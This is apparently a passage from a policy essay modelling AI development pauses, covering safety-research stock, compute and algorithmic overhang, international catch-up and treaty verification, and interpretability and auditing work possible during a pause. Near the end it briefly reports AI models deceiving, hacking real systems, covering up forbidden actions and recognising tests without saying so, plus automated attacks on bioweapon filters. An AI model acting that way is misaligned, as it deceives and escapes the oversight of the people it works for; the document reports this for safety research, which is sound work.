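Gan's model of a frontier lab shows the difference in less arbitrary units. At a given capability and pace of development, each extra 0.69 units of safety stock (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. If a regulator caps the hazard, the required stock is the natural logarithm of the ratio of raw hazard to the cap, where raw hazard is what a model would pose with no safety research behind it. Each doubling of raw hazard therefore requires another 0.69 units. If raw hazard rises exponentially with capability, the required stock rises linearly, and it accelerates only if raw hazard rises faster than exponentially. Measured in researcher-years, however, the requirement could still accelerate in the exponential case, because each successive halving might take more work.

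In Gan's scenario, just operating the model at the end of the takeoff period would carry a raw hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap of 0.0492. The lab therefore needs at least 4.05 units of stock, enough to halve the hazard nearly six times. At full speed it accumulates 0.086 units a month for 18 months, for a total of 1.55. A 12-month pause at the start would add 1.03 units if safety research continued at its usual rate and development then followed the same path as it would have without the pause. Gan uses this case, in which h is zero, as a benchmark to isolate the effect of time. The lab finishes with 2.58 units, still well short of the 4.05 it needs.

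That pause fails the restart margin's all-or-nothing standard. Yet the added stock removes 64 per cent of the hazard at every later level, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 39 per cent, not counting the danger of waiting. Gan assumed a drop of about this size, choosing the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would leave a 40 per cent risk.

A strict cap also imposes a minimum waiting time, which rearranging the pauses can't shorten. Even with every chip devoted to safety research, Gan's lab would need 17.2 months to accumulate 4.05 units. If the research were half as productive, the lab would need 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows before a rival could catch up.

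### One example on three curves

Suppose capability normally grows by 1 level a year and the safety stock by 4 units. Suppose also, generously, that a pause does not slow safety research at all, so p is also 4. Capability is now at level 3, and the stock is 10 units. The three curves are R = 15, R = 5C and R = (5/3)C². Each gives a requirement of 15 units today, so developers start 5 units short.

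On the flat curve, a pause of 1.25 years closes the shortfall for good.

On the proportional curve with no stored-up capability, the same 1.25-year pause also closes the gap, but the gap reopens as soon as development resumes because the requirement then rises by 5 units a year and the stock by 4. A pause of 2.25 years produces a margin of 4 units, which lasts four years after development resumes.

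Stored-up capability makes the required pause longer. If h is 0.3, closing the shortfall takes 2 years. If h is 0.7, it takes 10 years, because only half a unit of each year's research is left after covering the growth in the requirement. Above 0.8, no pause is long enough. At 0.9, each year of waiting widens the shortfall by half a unit. Even so, each year leaves developers with 0.4 more units of research than they would have had at the same capability without a pause.

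A pause closes much less of the gap on the accelerating curve. With h at 0.3, the best pause lasts 3.33 years and reduces the shortfall only from 5 units to 3.33. However, the frontier moves from level 3 to level 4 during that time, and developers who reached level 4 without pausing would be 12.67 units short. If research during the pause ran at 1 unit a year instead of 4, the same pause would leave developers 13.33 units short, which is worse than not pausing.

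| Curve | p | h | Pause, in years | Margin when the pause ends | Margin at the same capability without a pause | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | −5 | Margin grows |
| Proportional | 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | −5 | Shortfall reopens at once |
| Proportional | 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 | −5 | Margin lasts four years |
| Proportional | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | −5.6 | Shortfall reopens at once |
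| Proportional | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | −6 | −6.8 | Shortfall widens |
| Accelerating | 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 | −5 | Margin lasts about seven months |
| Accelerating | 4 | 0.3 | 3.33 | −3.33 | −12.67 | Shortfall widens |
| Accelerating | 1 | 0.3 | 3.33 | −13.33 | −12.67 | Shortfall widens |

The results on the accelerating curve are very sensitive to h. A pause of 2.75 years closes the shortfall when h is 0.2, but it takes 5.2 years when h is 0.25. From about 0.254, no pause closes it, and from 0.4 even a short pause makes the restart margin worse. Anyone who recommends a long pause because alignment gets harder with capability therefore needs a good estimate of how much capability will build up during the pause.

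How far extra research extends developers' safety range also depends on the shape of the curve. In the 3.33-year pause with p at 4 and h at 0.3, developers reach level 4 with 23.33 units of research stock instead of 14. On the proportional curve, this extends their safety range from level 2.8 to level 4.67, which is past the frontier. On the accelerating curve, it extends the range from level 2.9 to level 3.74, which is still short of the frontier.

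### Why a single pause may only postpone the shortfall

After the restart, the margin changes by s − g·R′ a year. An ordinary pause changes none of these three quantities. If the requirement was growing faster than safety research was advancing before the pause, it will do so again afterwards, and the developers will use up whatever margin they have built.

People made a version of this objection in 2023, when the proposal was for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of that debate, describes the worry that after six months everyone would be more or less back where they started, or even worse off because of the overhang. In the example above, a six-month pause on the proportional curve with no stored-up capability reduces the shortfall from 5 units to 3. Two years after the restart, the shortfall is back at 5, but by then the frontier has reached level 5, where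 developers who had never paused would be 7 units short. The pause therefore leaves a lasting gain of 2 units of research. Whether those 2 units matter again depends on whether risk falls gradually.

One way to make the benefit last is to change what happens after the pause. In the online discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one commenter argues that a pause is useful only insofar as people use it to set up governance that continues to reduce risk afterward. Under the formula with the proportional curve, once developers have closed the shortfall, such governance could keep it closed by limiting them to 0.8 levels a year instead of 1, since the requirement would then rise by 4 units a year, as fast as the stock. It could also let them go at full speed but require a three-month stop after each year of progress. If capability built up at 0.3 levels a year during these stops, each would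 have to last nearly five months.

No fixed speed limit works indefinitely on the accelerating curve. With safety research at 4 units a year, developers can sustain 0.4 levels a year at level 3 but only 0.2 at level 6. Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each new level to a single pause after which the race "resumes unaltered", and this arithmetic supports that preference. But such restraint could become increasingly demanding if safety research did not speed up along with capability.

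A one-off pause can be enough if the curve levels off. Suppose the proportional curve stops rising at level 7, where it requires 35 units. The margin from the 2.25-year pause lasts four years, just long enough for developers to reach that level. After that, the stock keeps growing while the requirement stays at 35 units. People who expect researchers to find a general solution within a few capability levels can therefore support one well-timed pause, but anyone who expects the required work to keep growing has reason to ask what will replace the pause when it ends.

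### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat capability and safety as single numbers. If researchers spend the pause learning to build narrower, less dangerous kinds of AI, they may lower the requirement itself, in which case both formulas understate the pause's value. The formulas overstate it if some of the research applies only to current models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start that moves research compute into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over to later models, but by 44 points if half of it has lost its value by the end of the takeoff period.

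Constant rates are also unrealistic, especially in a long pause. Researchers may run out of questions that existing models can answer, in which case p would fall and the formulas would overstate the value of the later years. But h may fall as well. AI Impacts points out that progress in AI attracts revenue, investment and talent, and provides tools that speed up further research. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, which makes a full return to the old trend less likely and strengthens the case for pausing. After the restart, AI that automates its own development could raise g steeply. Unless safety research also accelerated, a margin expected to last four years might last only a few months.

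An instant jump is the most pessimistic assumption about the moment development restarts. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considers a five-year ban followed by extremely rapid growth, or even a discontinuity, that returns AI to its earlier trend, and finds no such case in the history of other technologies. If developers catch up gradually, the margin on the first day is better than the formula suggests, and safety researchers have time to work while capabilities advance. The gain over not pausing is then p·d minus the safety research that would have been done in the time developers save by catching up. This holds whether they save that time in one jump or over several years.

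A lab can make up much of the delay even without a jump. If Gan's lab halts capability research for the first 12 months of the takeoff period and then resumes with its usual share of compute, it reaches the first new capability level 12 months late, the halfway point about six months late and the end of the period about five months late. If safety research continued at its usual rate throughout, the lab would finish with about five extra months of it rather than twelve. Catching up gradually is therefore better for developers at the restart than a jump, but the pause's benefit can keep shrinking for as long as the extra compute makes them faster.

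Neither formula counts state hazard. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on agreements between countries, Gan (2026) notes that a lab that slows down spends more months at each level. With an instant jump, developers spend no time at the levels they skip. On a peaked curve, those could include the most dangerous levels, which would make the pause look far better than it is.

Finally, the formulas assume that nobody learns anything special from the models in between. This exaggerates the jump in capability. AI Impacts notes that a huge training run would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier, so stored-up chips alone won't deliver the full capability that the formulas predict. The assumption also makes the pause look better for safety than it is, because developers who jump from level 3 to level 4 never study a model at level 3.5, which might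 have revealed problems that no amount of work at level 3 would uncover. A single jump also leaves no room for the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied. A release in stages would recover some of this learning if developers stopped long enough at each stage to use it.

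## Estimating what keeps advancing during a pause

A pause adds to the safety stock at later capability levels only if it preserves a larger fraction of normal safety research than of normal capability growth. The fraction of capability growth that continues, h/g, depends on what the pause stops. A ban on large training runs alone lets factories continue making chips, builders finish data centres, researchers test new methods on small models, and companies outside the ban operate as before. Nobody has measured h/g, but growth figures exist for most of the inputs to capability growth.

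### Chips and data centres

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of computing power rose at about the same pace, 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

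The largest projects grow faster than the total stock of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. After a one-year pause, growth in the chip stock alone would allow a run about 2.6 times as large. To reach the usual fivefold increase, developers would have to use a larger share of their chips for the run or train for longer.

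Neither a halt to training nor a rule that all compute must serve customers would slow the growth in chips. The rule might even speed it up, since customers' payments would finance more chips. Only limits on making chips, selling them or building data centres would slow the growth, and they would do so gradually. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then held steady at today's rate, the first year would add about 92 per cent to all the computing power sold so far. After two years the total would be 2.8 times its original size, compared with 6.25 times on the usual trend.

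Individual companies are expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In models of a single lab, such as Gan's, compute often quadruples every year. That rate is plausible for a leading company but too fast for the world's stock of chips.

### Algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which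 has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, looks at the model that needed the least compute to reach each level of ability and estimates sixtyfold. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates 1.6-fold when data and model size stay the same.

The estimates differ partly because much of the gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining old and new designs at several scales. Switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which language models now use, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. In one comparison, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in a small run, but only a twenty-sixth in a run thirty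 times as large. Improvements that helped equally at every scale together produced only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year.

If that is right, a pause that freezes the size of training runs also freezes much of what people call algorithmic progress. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used small models and the result for modern systems depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho points out that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Companies can keep improving data during a training ban by filtering text, generating synthetic examples or building practice environments for later models.

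Suppose a law forbids training runs larger than one tenth of the one that produced today's best model. Better algorithms would eventually let a developer match that model without breaking the law, and the estimates imply very different dates:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match today's best model under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
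| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The fast figures are suitable for judging how soon a fixed cap stops excluding anyone, but they overstate how much capability builds up at the frontier. Catching up with an existing model is easier than surpassing it, partly because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Ho notes that distillation makes a known level of capability easier to reach but gives no access to higher levels.

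Stopping algorithmic research completely would require stopping experiments, including small ones that need few chips and are hard to detect. Even then, people would keep having ideas, though many would turn out to be worthless. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how often improvements that work in small models fail in large ones. During a ban on large training runs, developers would accumulate methods untested at full size, and after the restart they would need time to find out which ones work.

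### Researchers

The number of staff at AI labs has grown almost as fast as the number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that headcount has grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and about 2.4-fold at AI labs overall since the release of ChatGPT. A ban on training does not stop companies from hiring. A fall in investment might, and so might a rule moving staff to safety research, though those staff would keep their skills and could return to capability work afterwards.

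Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of all the research done so far slightly more than doubles efficiency, meaning how much research work AI can do with a given amount of compute. At recent growth rates, a year of work by the present staff adds about 86 per cent to the research already done. Under a hiring freeze, efficiency would therefore rise 1.9-fold in a year instead of the usual 2.5-fold. If half the researchers also moved to safety, it would rise about 1.5-fold, which is 42 per cent of normal growth on a logarithmic scale. These figures ignore duplicated effort.

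### AI tools that speed up research

A ban on stronger models holds the quality of researchers' AI tools constant, but researchers can still use more of them and get better at using them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, but it suggests that researchers are still finding new uses for the models they already have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports an early sign of the effect on output. Among contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the share of working days on which someone completed a very demanding piece of code rose from about 2 per cent in spring 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later.

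The number of AI workers would also keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than their raw computing power. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that better algorithms alone cut the price of a given level of model performance to about a third each year. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, companies could run roughly fourteen times as many copies of the same model by the end. A measure of the best model's capability would not show this increase.

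Tadepalli models whether software progress could sustain itself even if a pause froze both the supply of chips and the number of researchers. The model finds that the share of research tasks AI can perform and the efficiency of AI would both have to improve fast enough. If the share grows too slowly, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If AI takes on more tasks without needing less compute for each, a fixed supply of chips has to be divided among more work.

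On Tadepalli's scale, progress accelerates if both factors score above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but either could be below 1. Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations, so a pause that forbids stronger models but lets engineers make existing ones more efficient would allow progress on the factor more likely to limit acceleration. At the central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 per cent would be enough to prevent the acceleration.

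Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most important limit. Ho expects such limits to be strong and leans towards thinking that automating AI research will not accelerate it wildly. Freezing the chip supply would therefore probably slow research more than the model implies.

### The overhang argument and its critics

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the 2023 debate that this build-up could make a pause worse than no pause. Most proposals at the time covered training models but not developing hardware, which is hard to restrict because gamers and scientists use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. On that trend, a given budget would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the ban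 all at once, AI capability could jump suddenly. People would have little time to notice and correct faults, and the previous generation of AI systems might be too weak to help supervise the new one. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from such jumps.

For a pause of one or two years, better chips matter much less than this suggests. On the same trend, a dollar would buy only 1.3 times as much computing power after one year and 1.7 times as much after two. The rest of the recent growth in compute has come from companies spending more money, so the overhang from a short pause depends mainly on whether they keep increasing their spending.

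Compute may grow more slowly during a pause, because a pause would delay the earnings that investors expect from better models. Gan concedes that the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* ignores this effect, since it assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do. Nobody has estimated how much a pause would reduce investment. A short pause would probably reduce it least, because companies would keep building to be ready for the restart.

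Even if the chips were available, capability might not leap. The AI Impacts study *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no such leap in other technologies, even though many depend heavily on one input, as vehicles do on engines. Online discussion of the study produced two partial exceptions. Land speed records showed some catching up, but it did not last, and few people were trying to break them. The US navy may have grown in a similar way between the world wars, but no other great power's navy did, and fleet size depends more on international politics than on technology.

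This is evidence against assuming a leap, but AI may be unusual because developers can improve a model by using more chips with a known method. However, adding chips brings diminishing returns, which Belrose cites as a reason to expect gradual progress without a pause. Diminishing returns would also limit the jump after a pause. The study acknowledges that it might be better not to pause yet if we knew catch-up growth would follow.

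Governments could also lift the ban in stages. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and developers have enough chips to return to the old trend after a one-year pause. If the rules let them do so over three years, compute would grow about 8.5-fold a year during that time. If the rules kept growth at fivefold, developers would never return to the old trend, but the government would have to keep enforcing the limit while companies held chips they could not use for training. Belrose objects that even a staged release would be faster than normal progress, and doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule, especially with a foreign rival catching up. (A quick return has one advantage, since it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level.)

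The overhang argument is therefore strong against a long training ban that does not cover hardware and ends abruptly, but much weaker against a short pause with rules for the restart.

### When only some developers pause

If one lab pauses while others of similar strength continue, the frontier keeps advancing. For the world as a whole, h/g is close to 1, so the pause gives safety researchers almost no extra time before stronger systems arrive. The lab can still use its compute for safety research, but it would be studying models that its competitors had overtaken.

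Unlike a narrower pause, one covering every lab in the leading country, currently the United States, stops the frontier until someone else reaches it. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the biggest American one. Yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, much less than one would expect from the difference in computing power. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and in October 2026 the best of these were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. During a pause, some American researchers might also move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies, and Belrose expects the least cautious to go first.

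### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan explains why a country that is six months ahead could halt for more than six months before a follower catches up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, whether from publications, from the leader's models or by theft. When the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it advances more slowly.

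Suppose the leader is 6 units ahead and both countries advance by 1 unit a month. The follower gains 0.8 units from copying and 0.2 from its own research. After the leader halts, copying goes on closing about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less. The gap shrinks to 1.9 units in the first six months, but the follower needs another six to close the rest. In Gan's notation, when the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

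T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. In the example δ is 0.133 and u is 3.9, which gives 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took the six-month lead and the catch-up time of about a year from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying would make them consistent. In the full model, where the follower's research speeds up over time, copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share. At 41 per cent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and with no copying it would take 6. A rival with as many chips as the leader would need 4.4 months.

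The leader can lengthen the interval by making copying harder. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for instance through chip export controls, adds 1.5 months.

A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead for much longer. In Gan's model, when the two are equally capable, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader can stay ahead indefinitely by giving capability research about 0.86 per cent of its compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it gives only 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But a leader that stays close to the 0.86 per cent threshold eventually has almost no lead left, so if it discovered a serious problem, it could not halt without losing that lead.

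The benefit of a unilateral pause also depends on whether the first country to complete the takeoff period can end the danger from the other's AI as well as its own. If it can, Gan's scenario has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe when both countries race at full speed, and a 12-month pause by the leader, with its research compute moved to safety, reduces this to 29 per cent. If it can't, and the follower carries on to the end, the pause reduces the risk only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent.

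### Why an agreement weakens with time

If both countries stop, neither loses ground, and the pause can last longer than the catch-up time. But each may be tempted to continue in secret. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two years. The gap between the models doesn't change while both countries are paused, so tracking that gap alone would not reveal that the catch-up time is shrinking.

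Gan uses a simple game to work out when cooperation stops being worthwhile. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and is not caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it early enough, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because the cheat's expected payoff is then 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

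The less time inspectors have, the more intensive and expensive inspections must be to reach a 32 per cent chance of detection. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the costs Gan assumes, 1.5 is enough to reach 32 per cent if inspectors have at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the countries would not voluntarily continue the pause.

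The two countries could extend the agreement by also committing to the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. If the risk in the game falls by the same proportion, cooperation becomes more valuable, so the countries pay for more inspection and have less reason to cheat. Inspectors then need only 5.44 months, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

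| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The time to answer cheating by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
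| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of inspections and the 12 months that the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. The model shows what follows from these inputs, including the fall in catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74. The agreement would last longer if compute grew more slowly. Under Gan's formula for two equally strong countries, in which cheating succeeds after a year's worth of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4. With Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold yearly growth in place of Gan's fourfold, it holds until about month 16.7.

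Two of Gan's assumptions are especially questionable. The first is that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat, even though in the same model the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The second is that the game's risks are milder than the takeoff scenario's. With the scenario's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

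A 32 per cent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time. A five-year pause, which some treaty plans envisage, would run past every date in the table unless inspections became cheaper or compute grew more slowly.

### A checklist for estimating what a pause lets through

The steps below estimate h/g, using the example of a one-year American ban on training runs larger than any so far. In this example, companies may keep buying chips, but they stop hiring and move half their capability researchers to safety.

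1. Find out who is outside the pause. If any of them is already at the frontier, set h/g to 1 and go no further. Otherwise, compare the length of the pause with the catch-up time. If the nearest rival needs 12 months, the frontier stands still for the whole year. If it needs 7.6, the last 4.4 months are ordinary development at the rival's speed.
2. Divide normal capability growth between compute and software. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software supplied 46 per cent of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, with a plausible range of 31 to 71 per cent. That leaves 54 per cent for compute.
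3. Multiply the compute part by the fraction of chip growth that continues. This is 1 if purchases are unrestricted and 0 if nobody adds chips. If sales merely stop growing, it is about 0.7 in the first year and 0.4 in the second. The example keeps all 54 points.
4. Multiply the software part by the fraction of research progress that continues. With half the researchers and no hiring, this is about 0.42, which leaves 19 points. Raise the figure if AI tools are making the remaining researchers much more productive, and lower it if the ban also stops their experiments.
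5. Add the two parts, and repeat the sum with the ends of the range in step 2. The example gives 73 per cent, with a range of 59 to 82.
6. Allow for the rules at the restart. The 73 per cent is what developers could use if nothing held them back. If the rules keep training runs to their normal growth from the old level, the stored-up chips add nothing to capability and only the 19 per cent from software remains.
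7. Compare the result with the fraction of normal safety research that continues. In the example, safety research must keep up at least 73 per cent of its usual pace if developers can use their new chips at once, or 19 per cent if they can't. The researchers who moved to safety make either figure easier to reach, provided that they can do useful work without newer models.

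## Estimating how much safety research a pause allows

Whether safety research can reach the 73 per cent of its usual pace that the American ban requires, or the 19 per cent that is enough under strict restart rules, depends on four things that a pause may change:

- the number of people and chips working on safety
- the models that researchers may study
- the models that they may use as research assistants
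- the models that they may train for safety experiments

The ban would leave today's best models available to study and to use as assistants, and would still allow smaller training runs. It could also free people and chips for safety work. A rule that all compute must serve customers would keep the same models in use, but would leave researchers no chips for experiments or training.

### The dispute over frontier access

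In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose reasoned that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to observe how a model behaves, try a correction and see whether it works. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, which would leave researchers little to correct. Belrose also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable, and doubted that one could make much progress while the other was stopped.

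The historical evidence for this view comes from the years before GPT-3 (2020), when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and in Belrose's opinion they produced little of use and several misleading ideas. But researchers in a pause would still have the strongest models built so far. The earlier record is therefore good evidence against banning the use of AI models for research, but much weaker evidence against banning the development of stronger ones.

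Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those problems directly. Belrose's own argument also supports this view, because researchers have something to correct when a model misbehaves.

However, if researchers learned more from the stronger models of 2026 than from those of 2023, they may learn still more from the models of 2028, and a pause would delay that learning. Gan considers a variant of the takeoff scenario in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Because capability rises slowly at first in that scenario, productivity would grow by only 38 per cent in the first twelve months. Researchers who spent those months with the starting model would accomplish about 88 per cent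 as much as researchers who always had the newest one. If productivity rose tenfold over the whole period, they would accomplish about 75 per cent as much. These losses are modest but would be larger once capability was rising quickly.

The calculation assumes that productivity changes smoothly, which is wrong if some dangerous behaviour appears only in systems well beyond today's. The dispute over frontier access is therefore mostly about whether today's systems already have the problems that matter in stronger ones.

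People also disagree about how much work remains. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, doubts that we are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Someone who agrees could still expect safety research to go well during a pause. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

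### What researchers can still learn from existing models

Interpretability research from late 2026 suggests that researchers still have much to learn from existing models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata finds that ordinary design improvements to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. In the original network, almost none of these neurons seemed to have an understandable job. This was part of the evidence that led many researchers to believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and can't be understood until they are untangled. Cammarata instead blames flaws in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for studying it.

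Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers spent years working around a problem they could have solved using small, old networks. A companion study of language models by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, leaving far less activity to explain. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the labs' own models, whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

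Researchers can also use existing models to show that an accepted safety method doesn't work. Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model through further training, called unlearning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open-weight models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who had counted those methods at full value had overestimated the safety stock, and discovering this didn't require a new frontier model.

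Much of this work is open to people outside the labs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Their results are preliminary, but they have released the code and a demonstration on an open model. The field is also small enough to grow quickly. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse-engineering models. A few hundred researchers moving from capability work would more than double that number, although they would need time to learn the field.

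On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly been trying to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into understandable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

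Work that produces results within 18 months could do so during a pause of one or two years, and it uses existing models. But Anthropic's team changed course partly because recent models had hacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers could not have investigated such cases if development had stopped earlier. A pause might also partly reverse this change, since a team that does not have to deal with a new model every few months has time for slower, more basic research.

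### How much of the research AI can do

Human safety researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith thinks the harder versions of the alignment problem would require a very long pause if humans had to do all the work. He thinks the key goal of restraint is to make room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

AI agents can already do some of the auditing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool starts as two copies of the model. One turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions come to capture more of the information in the numbers. Before the release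 of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

The researchers then gave the tool to AI agents and had them investigate a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. The agents outperformed the comparison methods and could succeed even without seeing the data that produced the misaligned behaviour.

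Automated testing has also advanced faster than one company planned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal the company set in February 2026 for testing the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It wanted its own methods to find ways past the filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success. It built an automated system, compared it with the programme's results on biological weapons from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

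Agents also wrote the neuron descriptions in the study by Tigges and colleagues, who tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. All these results can be scored, because an agent either finds the planted fault or misses it, and a filter either holds or fails. Cotton-Barratt was concerned about safety research that can't be scored this way, such as deciding whether an argument for one model's safety would still hold for a much stronger model. None of these experiments tests that ability, so they justify a high estimate of progress in testing and auditing during a pause, but not of progress in theoretical research.

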